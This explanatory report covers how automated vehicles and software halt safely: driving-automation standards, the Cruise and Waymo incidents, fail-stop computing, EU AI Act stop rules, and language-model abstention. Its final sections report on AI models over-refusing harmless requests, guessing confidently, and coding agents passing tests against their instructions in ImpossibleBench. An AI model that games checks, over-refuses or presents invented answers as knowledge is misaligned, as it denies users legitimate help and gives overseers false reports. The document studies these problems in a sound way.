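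Despite the name, SAE and FAME require the stop only to reduce the risk, not to make it as low as possible or even acceptable.

J3016 dates from April 2021, and a newer edition may be close or already out. The joint ISO version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is marked "to be revised". GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists an agenda for a UN meeting on 7–11 December 2026 that includes "SAE J3016-2026".

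### What happens at levels 3 and 4

J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, called its operational design domain, but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4 the car is still limited to its operational design domain, but it must also handle its own failures. The response to a failure is called the fallback.

Suppose a level 3 car is driving in a motorway traffic jam when one of its radars fails.

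1. The system asks the person in the driver's seat to take over.
2. It keeps driving for at least several seconds, perhaps more slowly.
3. The person takes over. They can carry on to their destination if the car is fit to drive, or stop it somewhere safe if it is not.
4. If the person does not respond, the car may brake to a controlled stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lights.

A level 4 car with the same fault does not need the person. It might pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights, turn off its motor and call for help. If the car loses both main and backup power, the automated driving system can no longer do any of this, and a simpler function elsewhere in the vehicle may stop the car where it is.

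SAE calls that last resort a failure mitigation strategy, not a minimal risk manoeuvre, because the vehicle performs it rather than the automated driving system. SAE puts the stop for the unresponsive level 3 user in the same category. However, *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) lists a level 3 user's failure to take over among the events that can start a minimal risk manoeuvre. If a level 3 user falls asleep and the car stops in its lane, one engineer could therefore record a minimal risk manoeuvre and another a failure mitigation strategy. The answer depends on which software applied the brakes, which an observer at the roadside could not determine.

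### Smith's criticism of the term

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has worked on J3016, argues in a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that the standard's definition of "minimal risk condition" is ambiguous. Under the standard, the form of this condition depends on the system failure, the operational design domain and the conditions at the time. Smith points out that this lets a badly designed system meet the definition by doing very little.

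Defining the minimal risk condition as whatever the system can achieve in the circumstances would eliminate level 3. Under that definition, a system that can only stop in its own lane reaches its minimal risk condition every time. Since reliably reaching that condition without human help makes a system level 4, the classic level 3 system, which stops in its lane when the driver ignores a takeover request, would also be level 4.

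Smith proposes splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best the automated driving system can achieve given its faults and limits. The *expected* condition is the best a working system could achieve in the same vehicle on the same road. A system that cannot reach the expected condition has failed, but it should still reduce the risk as much as it can.

| What happens to a level 4 car | Attainable condition | Expected condition | Has the driving system failed? |
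|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane | No |
| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane | No |
| A collision with a deer destroys key sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder | Yes |

All three cars end up in the same place with their hazard lights on. In the first two cases, no system could have done better. In the third, the car could still move and the shoulder was free, but the system could no longer detect whether the way was clear. Smith considers this a failure, but not necessarily one that reflects badly on the designers, since every safety analysis accepts some failures.

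The main difficulty, as Smith admits, is deciding where to draw the boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator could belong to either, particularly in a car designed from the start to drive itself. But J3016 already relies on this boundary for its failure mitigation strategy, so the proposal does not introduce a new problem.

The distinction seems worth having because, without it, a company that leaves out a backup sensor also lowers the standard its stops have to meet.

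### Lane, shoulder or refuge

Smith also proposed a hierarchy of places to stop, from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a car park or the entrance of a hospital emergency department. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* similarly argues that a vehicle needs several ranked conditions because its systems can degrade in many ways.

García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* (2026), describe a ranking that follows one from BSI. From lowest to highest risk, it runs:

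- designated parking areas
- lay-bys
- hard shoulders
- soft shoulders
- side roads
- bus or cycle lanes
- a traffic lane, when the stop blocks all traffic

The order can change with the weather, traffic, the shape of the road and what the vehicle is carrying. A hard shoulder with a crash barrier right beside it may be too narrow to use.

The best place to stop is often the hardest to reach, so the risk of getting there also matters. Suppose a car on a motorway has lost part of its view to one side. The table gives invented risks of a serious crash, in chances per million.

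| | Getting there | Each minute stopped | Total if help takes 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 10 | 100 | 510 | 3,010 | 12,010 |
| Pull onto the shoulder | 1,000 | 10 | 1,050 | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| Drive on to a refuge | 1,500 | 1 | 1,505 | 1,530 | 1,620 |

Stopping in the lane is the safest choice if help arrives within 11 minutes. After that the shoulder is safer, and after about 56 minutes the refuge is safest. A company with a quick recovery crew could therefore justify stops that would be reckless for a company whose crew takes an hour. The calculation leaves out the delay to other road users. A car stopped for half an hour in a lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour forces 600 of them to go around it.

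García and colleagues propose building more refuges. An emergency refuge lane runs beside the hard shoulder and has room for several cars. It is easy to reach but close to traffic. A safe harbour is a parking area away from the main carriageway, for example on unused land between the ramps of a junction. It holds more cars and is better protected, but a damaged car may not be able to reach it.

In a trial to find out how much space a refuge lane needs, three drivers each parked behind a stationary car ten times at each of three speeds (10, 20 and 30 km/h), for a total of 90 stops. The results can help engineers decide how long to make the lane, but because people did the driving, they do not show whether a car with a broken sensor could use it.

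A ranking of stopping places is also incomplete unless it accounts for why the vehicle stopped. BSI Flex 1888, a guide titled *Minimal Risk Events (MRX) for Automated Vehicles*, treats the trigger, the manoeuvre and the stopped condition as a single event, and sorts both manoeuvres and conditions by risk. Its second version also covers stops that a person requests and other responses to a partial loss of function. The Cruise collision in San Francisco shows why the analysis should include the trigger.

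### The Cruise collision

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. Then it started to pull over. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), it dragged her about 6 metres (20 feet) at up to 11 km/h before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

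After running someone over, a Cruise driverless car pulled over to clear the lane when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise explained in its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Moving out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor side impact.

Any ranking based only on location would have favoured the taxi's move to the edge of the road, which is normally safer than a traffic lane. The taxi's first stopping place was worse for traffic but much safer for the pedestrian. The taxi could not reliably detect that she was underneath it, and a driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look.

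Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so they would remain stationary after certain collisions. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Under the recall, the pullover counted as a safety defect, even though it was an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition.

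The DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Much of the dispute was about the second movement. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA covered the collision but left out the dragging, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. In November 2024 it also admitted in a criminal case to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

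Those first reports show how easily a record can miss the important part of an event. Crash forms collect details about the impact, which the other driver had caused in this case, but the driving system alone was responsible for what happened afterwards.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis from Waymo stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes with their hazard lights flashing, and some blocked other vehicles. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

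Waymo explained three days later that its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a vehicle also sends staff a request to confirm its assessment of the situation. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some waited in the road for a reply and added to the congestion.

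A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose 600 taxis each ask for help once every 40 minutes of driving, which makes 15 requests a minute, and the staff can answer only 12. At first the queue grows by about three taxis a minute. Waiting taxis make no new requests, so the queue stops growing once 480 taxis are moving and 120 are standing still:

480 ÷ 40 = 12 requests a minute

Each of the 120 then waits about 120 ÷ 12 = 10 minutes. With staff for 18 requests a minute, hardly any would wait that long. Halving the number of requests would also clear the queue. Waymo chose a similar approach, saying it would give its vehicles information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

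Each request for confirmation was reasonable by itself. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. But a power cut affects every vehicle in the area at once, just as one batch of contaminated fuel can affect both engines of an aeroplane. An estimate that assumed taxis would need confirmation one at a time would therefore have been far too optimistic.

Waymo described the problem as delayed responses during an unusual event, and emphasised the junctions its vehicles had crossed. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services, said it was looking into the stoppages. These stops would be hard to excuse under Smith's definitions. Human drivers were still getting through the streets, if slowly, so the limitation was in Waymo's own system and staffing.

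It is unclear whether the stops were minimal risk conditions. ISO 23793-1 excludes temporary stops, such as those made because surrounding conditions have changed, when the system can still drive. A taxi that waits ten minutes for permission and then drives off has arguably only paused. Its stop would not be counted as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even though it delays the drivers behind it in much the same way.

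Waymo vehicles were stranded in traffic again on 4 July 2026.

### How stopped vehicles get in the way

City records and other public reports describe many smaller incidents in which driverless vehicles blocked traffic, interfered with emergency crews, or kept passengers or pedestrians from getting where they needed to go. A wheelchair user, for instance, may be unable to leave a taxi that has stopped away from the kerb. It helps to sort the incidents by which part of the driving system fell short.

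- **Perception:** the vehicle does not recognise something important, such as a fire hose, caution tape or a police officer's hand signal.
- **Planning:** it recognises the scene but chooses a bad response, such as stopping in the only lane an ambulance can use.
- **Control:** it needs to move but cannot, or nobody on the spot can move it.

One incident can belong to all three. In January 2023 a Cruise vehicle approached hoses that San Francisco firefighters were using. It did not correctly interpret the hoses or the people shouting at it, and the firefighters said they could stop it only by breaking a window. Stopping earlier would have helped in this case, but in others fire crews needed the car to leave.

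Better sensors would not prevent every such stop. A police officer may wave a car through a red light or tell it to reverse out of a street, and a system that stops whenever a situation is unclear will do neither. Possible remedies include software that understands gestures and spoken instructions, and staff who can guide or drive the vehicle remotely. However, remote staff were the bottleneck in December 2025, so a company that depends on them has to plan for every vehicle needing help at once.

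Public records show what can go wrong but not how often. In August 2023 San Francisco's fire chief said the department had recorded 55 cases of interference by driverless vehicles so far that year. The figure does not account for the distance the vehicles had driven or how often human drivers got in the way. A city whose firefighters report every incident will also look worse than one that keeps no records.

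### What ISO 23793-1 tests

ISO 23793-1 was published in July 2024 and sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres. In a straight stop, the car brakes along its current heading. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay in its lane. The difference matters on a bend. A car that brakes from 72 km/h at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. On a curve with a radius of 500 metres, driving straight for that distance takes it off its line by:

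50² ÷ (2 × 500) = 2.5 metres

If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.9, it has only 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so it would finish 1.7 metres over the line.

The standard has two main tests. One checks the basic function, from the start of the manoeuvre to the stop, and the other checks whether a person can take over during the manoeuvre. The standard also sets requirements for braking, keeping the car stationary afterwards and informing people inside and outside it.

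ISO calls for the car to stop in the safest way it can, rather than the quickest, and accepts that this may break traffic rules. Once the manoeuvre has started, the system is not allowed to return to normal driving by itself. This rule is similar to the external reset that some engineers require of a fail-safe system.

The standard does not cover how the system detects a failure or decides to begin the manoeuvre. ISO explains that too many situations can trigger the manoeuvre and that the industry has not agreed how to classify them. A car could therefore pass both tests and still stop for a plastic bag, or fail to stop when it should. These tests would probably not have caught the Cruise or Waymo problem, because neither involved poor braking.

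### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 157 was the first international regulation for a level 3 system. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, originally up to 60 km/h and now up to 130 km/h. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds after the request. It must turn on its hazard lights and should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

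| Speed | Distance in the 10 seconds | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 202 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

These figures assume that the car keeps a constant speed until it brakes. At 130 km/h it covers more than half a kilometre after detecting a problem, so the system has to keep working well enough to drive that far. After the manoeuvre, the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

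A much broader regulation, UN Regulation 185, followed in 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted it on 24 June. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some smaller vehicles. The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries on 30 July. They normally have six months to object, so the regulation is unlikely to take effect before the end of January 2027. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a parallel text for countries, such as the United States, that do not use the UN's type-approval system. NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft to help form the US government's position.

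Regulation 185 relies more on the manufacturer's safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough) and on monitoring the vehicle in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. This suits a system that encounters countless different situations, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgement.

The drafters also replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of the regulation's tables with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs. "Mitigated" is more accurate, because it means only that the stop has reduced the risk. The regulation specifies when the vehicle must reach this condition but not how or where. Under a proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The proposal's examples are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder,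 leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space. The term therefore covers Smith's whole hierarchy.

The rules also forbid vehicles from disrupting traffic unreasonably, though the draft guidance allows ordinary behaviour such as waiting for a gap before turning. The system also needs a strategy for responding to instructions from police and other road safety staff, such as an order to pull over or move out of the way. Manufacturers may meet this requirement by using remote staff or by letting the officer drive the car.

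GlobalAutoRegs also lists plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029.

### What regulators count

The Cruise and Waymo events might not appear in a national database, because most reporting rules apply only to crashes. NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, so they don't have to report a taxi that blocks a junction for an hour without contributing to a crash. A stopped taxi can fall under the order if it contributes to a crash between other vehicles, for example when one driver swerves around it into another. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew the data collection for three years in a streamlined form focused on safety-critical information. This would reduce paperwork but make the order even less likely to capture stoppages.

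California's DMV has long collected reports of disengagements, in which a test vehicle leaves automated mode because the technology has failed or the driver needs to take over for safety. These reports are of little use for assessing driverless taxis, which have no driver to take over, and cautious test drivers disengage more often than careless ones. In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with more specific ones, including one for vehicles that become immobilised. The state's Public Utilities Commission had already decided in November 2024 to collect data on stoppages from driverless taxi services.

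A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule. It also lets emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area, and the company must relay the order to its vehicles within two minutes. The notices could eventually be used to count obstructed emergencies, but the count would miss those in which no officer had time to write one.

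The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events and cases in which the vehicle fails to reach a minimal risk condition when it needs to. Regulation 185 has a similar item, and in April 2026 SAE proposed revising the guidance on this item. According to the summary of SAE's reasoning in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers do not have to report a vehicle that reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define an unsafe place. They also do not have to report conflicts with other road users while the vehicle is reaching the condition.

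A car that stops just beyond a blind bend illustrates Smith's objection. It has reached its mitigated risk condition, so the item records nothing unless the stop also leads to a reportable event, such as a crash.

The UK is still writing its detailed rules. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers require information from companies and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so it still has time to cover stoppages in the rules.

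| Rules | What has to be reported | A stop that blocks a lane but causes no crash |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | Crashes above certain thresholds | Not counted |
| California | Crashes, disengagements of test vehicles, stoppages of driverless taxis | Counted for driverless taxis |
| EU | Safety-critical events, failure to reach a minimal risk condition | Probably not counted if the vehicle stopped as intended |
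| UN Regulation 185 | Critical events, failure to reach a mitigated risk condition | Not counted under that item, even in an unsafe place |
| UK | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

The US nuclear regulator, by comparison, counts every unplanned scram because each one shows that something has upset the plant. A similar indicator for driverless vehicles might be the number of unplanned stops of more than two minutes in a traffic lane per million kilometres. It would have the same weakness as the scram count, because a company could improve its figures by making its vehicles less likely to stop. The indicator would need to appear next to the crash rate, so that anyone could see if one had fallen while the other rose.

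### The case for stopping when uncertain

A stationary car cannot run into anyone, and collisions are more dangerous at higher speeds. Stopping also gives the system, or a person helping it, time to work out what is happening. If a vehicle cannot determine whether a shape in the road is a plastic bag or a child, stopping is worth delaying a few drivers.

The crash record of a cautious fleet gives this argument some support. Waymo reported that in 127 million miles driven up to September 2025, its vehicles had 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The comparison covers everything the vehicles do differently, including never being drunk or tired, so it does not measure how much of the reduction comes from stopping. It also leaves out any harm to a patient who reached hospital late.

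The argument for stopping gets weaker the longer the stop lasts. Suppose that driving on through a dark junction has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring someone, and that waiting one minute for confirmation removes this risk but delays ten people. Preventing one injury then takes 100,000 stops, with a total delay of a million minutes, or about 1.9 years. Many people would accept that. If each wait lasts ten minutes, the total delay is 19 years. And if more than one in 100,000 of those longer stops seriously harms someone by holding up an ambulance, stopping causes more injuries than it prevents.

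Railways have a similar problem when a signal fails and defaults to red. They have staff and procedures ready so that trains can proceed under degraded working. A driverless taxi company needs an equivalent, with enough people to move its vehicles when many stop at once. Until it has one, the safety of a cautious stop depends partly on how many other vehicles are waiting for the same member of staff.

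## Software and AI systems that halt, abstain or refuse

A stopped program can be harder to detect than a driverless taxi stopped in the road. It may send nothing, and another program waiting for its answer cannot distinguish a stopped program from a slow one. Computer scientists have been defining good ways for a machine to stop since at least the early 1980s. Language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next, have added a new version of the problem because they often answer confidently when they should decline.

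### Fail-stop processors

Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, described a computer that halts automatically after any internal failure, before the effects become visible. A follow-up paper, Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, lists three properties of such a processor:

- It halts instead of producing a wrong result that other processors might see.
- Other processors can detect that it has halted.
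- Part of its storage survives the failure, and other processors can read it.

Suppose a bank's computer is moving £100 between two accounts and fails after taking the money from the first. An ordinary computer might carry on with a corrupted memory and add £1,000 to the second account, whereas a fail-stop computer halts. A second computer detects the halt, reads the storage that survived the failure, finds the half-finished transfer and completes it. Without that storage, the second computer would have no record that the money had already left the first account.

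Clean halts also reduce the number of computers a system needs. If a failed computer can give wrong answers, a system needs three computers to survive one failure, so that the two healthy ones can outvote the faulty one. If failed computers always halt cleanly, two are enough, because any answer that arrives is correct. To survive two failures, the system needs five computers if they can give wrong answers, but only three if they always halt cleanly.

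Engineers can only approximate a fail-stop processor. One method is to run the same program on two processors and halt if the results differ, much like composite fail-safety in railway signalling. This catches a hardware failure in either processor but not a bug in the program they share.

### Halting as a service failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. A computer that halts after a fault stops delivering its service, so under this definition a fail-stop processor can fail while working exactly as designed. The table applies the paper's terms to a program that reports the temperature of a tank.

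| What the program does | Term |
|---|---|
| Keeps showing the same reading while the temperature changes | Halt failure |
| Sends no readings at all | Silent failure, a special case of a halt failure |
| Sends meaningless readings at irregular times | Erratic failure |
| Sends a wrong reading on time | Content failure |
| Stops because an authorised operator is upgrading it | Service shutdown, which is not a failure |

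A service shutdown is "an intentional halt of service by an authorized entity". This definition covers an operator who switches a program off, but it is less clear whether it covers a program that stops itself, which depends on what the program is for. When a payment program rejects a transfer it cannot verify, the rejection is correct service if the program is supposed to reject such transfers, but a failure if its only function is to make payments. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only from its consequences.

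"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" defines fail-safe differently from the safety standards. Under its definition, a system is fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, and a failure is minor if the harm is about as great as the benefit of correct service. A fail-stop computer is therefore not necessarily fail-safe, since a halt might be minor in a temperature display but catastrophic in an aeroplane's flight controls.

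### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems, which include recruitment systems and some medical devices, but it does not require those systems to stop themselves. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output.

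*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75*, in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur or when it operates outside set boundaries. A provider could omit such a mechanism if the system is resilient in some other way.

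The Act does not define a safe state. A recruitment tool can probably just stop, as long as someone deals with the waiting applications, but the stop button on an AI system that adjusts a patient's ventilator would have to hand control to a simpler program or to a nurse.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed both, partly because the technical standards were late.

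| Type of system | Date the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, through separate rules that the Commission has to write | By 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

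The 2026 regulation also changes which AI systems count as safety components, and this affects whether they are classified as high-risk. A system that only improves a product's performance does not normally count, but it does if its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health and safety. If the only danger is that the system stops when it should not, its classification may depend on whether that stop counts as a failure.

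### Monitors that can switch an AI system off

The main international guidance on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) contains the full text.

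One design in the report, like the one in *Taming Silent Failures*, relies on a monitor. If the AI's output may be unsafe, the monitor switches to a backup, which may be a simpler controller or just a power cut. It has to do this while the equipment can still reach a safe state. Suppose an AI system moves a robot arm towards a barrier at 1 metre per second, and the brakes can slow the arm by 2.5 metres per second squared. The arm needs this distance to stop:

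1² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 0.2 metres

If the monitor takes 0.1 seconds to react, the arm travels another 0.1 metres in that time, so the monitor has to act at least 0.3 metres from the barrier. A limit of 1 metre would leave more room for error but would stop the arm during useful work. According to the report, simple limits can restrict an AI system so much that it behaves like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using AI.

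The monitor can check whether the input resembles the AI's training data, whether the output stays within known boundaries, or how confident the model is. Confidence must be carefully checked against real results, because image classifiers and similar models often "fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs", whereas a fail-stop processor is supposed to halt detectably instead of producing incorrect output.

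TR 5469 contains no requirements, but the TS 22440 technical specifications will include them. DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, as requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, gives examples and was a committee draft when voting closed on 11 April 2026.

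### Why language models guess

A language model abstains when it declines to answer because it does not know, or because the question has no definite answer. Abstaining is roughly what a fail-stop processor does, since the user can see that there is no answer instead of getting a wrong one. Models often fail to abstain even when users ask them to answer only if they know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

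Part of the explanation is the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. It can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but no pattern connects a person's name to a birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate on such facts after this stage should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong.

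Later training could teach the model to abstain. In principle, it is easy to build a system that never makes things up. It could look up answers in a database, use a calculator and otherwise reply "I don't know", but it would do badly on most of the tests that developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a mediocre answer containing invented facts.

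If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when it is uncertain. Letting the model search the web does not remove this incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

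### Scoring with a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. With a target of 75 per cent, the penalty is:

0.75 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 3 points

The paper gives 2 points for this target, apparently by mistake, since its formula gives 2 only for a target of about 67 per cent.

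| Chance that the answer is right | Average score for answering | Average score for abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | 0 | Answer |

Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties to discourage guessing.

The choice of penalty can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows below show the published results under different penalties.

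| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Abstained | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a 50% target (penalty 1) | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a 75% target (penalty 3) | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With either penalty for wrong answers, it scores far lower. Both models would then have done better by abstaining on every question, but the comparison is a little unfair because nobody had told them about a penalty.

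Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the confidence target, because a hidden penalty for errors favors models that answer more often when it is low and models that abstain more often when it is high. If the target is stated, a single model can be the best at every target by adjusting how often it answers. Testers can check this by asking the same questions with different targets and comparing the error rates. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in Nature, calls tests that state their penalties "open-rubric" evaluations.

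The scheme's main weakness is that it penalizes every wrong answer to a question equally, even though a wrong drug dose can kill and a wrong birthday is only embarrassing. Aviation rules set a different limit for each level of severity. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on who uses the model and for what. The scheme also has only three outcomes, so it cannot reward a model for asking a useful question or leaving out a doubtful detail.

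### Tests of abstention

*AbstentionBench* (2025), from researchers at Meta, combines 20 sets of questions, including many questions that a model should not answer directly. Some of these have no known answer, some leave out necessary information and others rest on a false premise. For instance, a question might ask how far a train went and give its travel time but not its speed.

In a test of 20 models, larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Further training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24 per cent worse on average, even in mathematics and science, where this training usually helps most. Careful instructions improved abstention but did not solve the problem. The effect of reasoning training fits the argument about incentives, since developers often train reasoning on problems that always have an answer. It does not prove the argument, because the test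 did not vary how developers had rewarded abstention.

A test of abstention also has to include questions that the model should answer. Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable questions and 100 answerable ones, and a model abstains on 60 of the unanswerable ones and 20 of the answerable ones. It has caught 60 per cent of the unanswerable questions, and 75 per cent of its abstentions (60 of 80) were justified. A model that always abstained would catch every unanswerable question, but only half of its abstentions would be justified. Answering an unanswerable question corresponds roughly to a missed demand in a safety system, and abstaining on an answerable one to a spurious trip.

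*AA-Omniscience* (November 2025), a newer test from the company Artificial Analysis, already penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 factual questions. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and abstaining scores zero, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 50 per cent. When the test appeared, only three of the models tested scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8 out of 100.

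### Refusing harmless requests

Models also refuse requests that they could answer but that might help someone cause harm. Over-refusal is the error of turning down a harmless request because it looks dangerous. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program.

*XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe requests of this kind and 200 similar ones that a model should refuse. One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of the safe requests. *OR-Bench* (2024) tested 32 models on a much larger collection. Models that refused more of the harmful requests usually also refused more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was close to 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

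Even a low rate of over-refusal can produce many unneeded refusals, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests:

- It refuses 990 harmful requests and answers 10.
- It refuses 9,990 harmless requests.

About 91 per cent of the system's refusals are unnecessary. That rate may be acceptable if the 10 requests it missed could help someone make a weapon, but not if the worst result is a rude poem.

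A model can give a partial answer instead of a full answer or a refusal. In August 2025, OpenAI described safe completions, a training method it used for GPT-5. The method rewards the most helpful answer that stays within safety rules, such as general advice without the dangerous details. A model that answers this way is closer to a fail-degraded system than to one that switches itself off. Partial answers are also harder to score, because someone has to judge how much of the answer was useful and how much was risky.

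### Agents that stop or ask for help

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files or using websites. Stopping halfway can leave changes incomplete, so a good halt may involve undoing them and explaining the problem to a person. Tests of agents differ in how they score this.

*τ-bench* (2024) simulates customer service. In some tasks, the customer asks for something that company policy forbids, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed. The agent passes if the company's database ends up in the correct state, which in these tasks means unchanged. A 2025 review of agent tests by Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38 per cent of the airline tasks. Like the safe failure fraction, the score gave credit for stopping whether or not there was a good reason to stop. The test would be harder to cheat if it also required the agent to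 tell the customer why it could not make the change.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives coding agents tasks in which the written instructions contradict the automatic checks. An agent can pass the checks only by ignoring the instructions, so every pass counts as cheating. On one set of tasks, letting the agents stop and ask a person for help cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent. Some of what looked like dishonesty may therefore have come from a setup that offered no acceptable way to stop.

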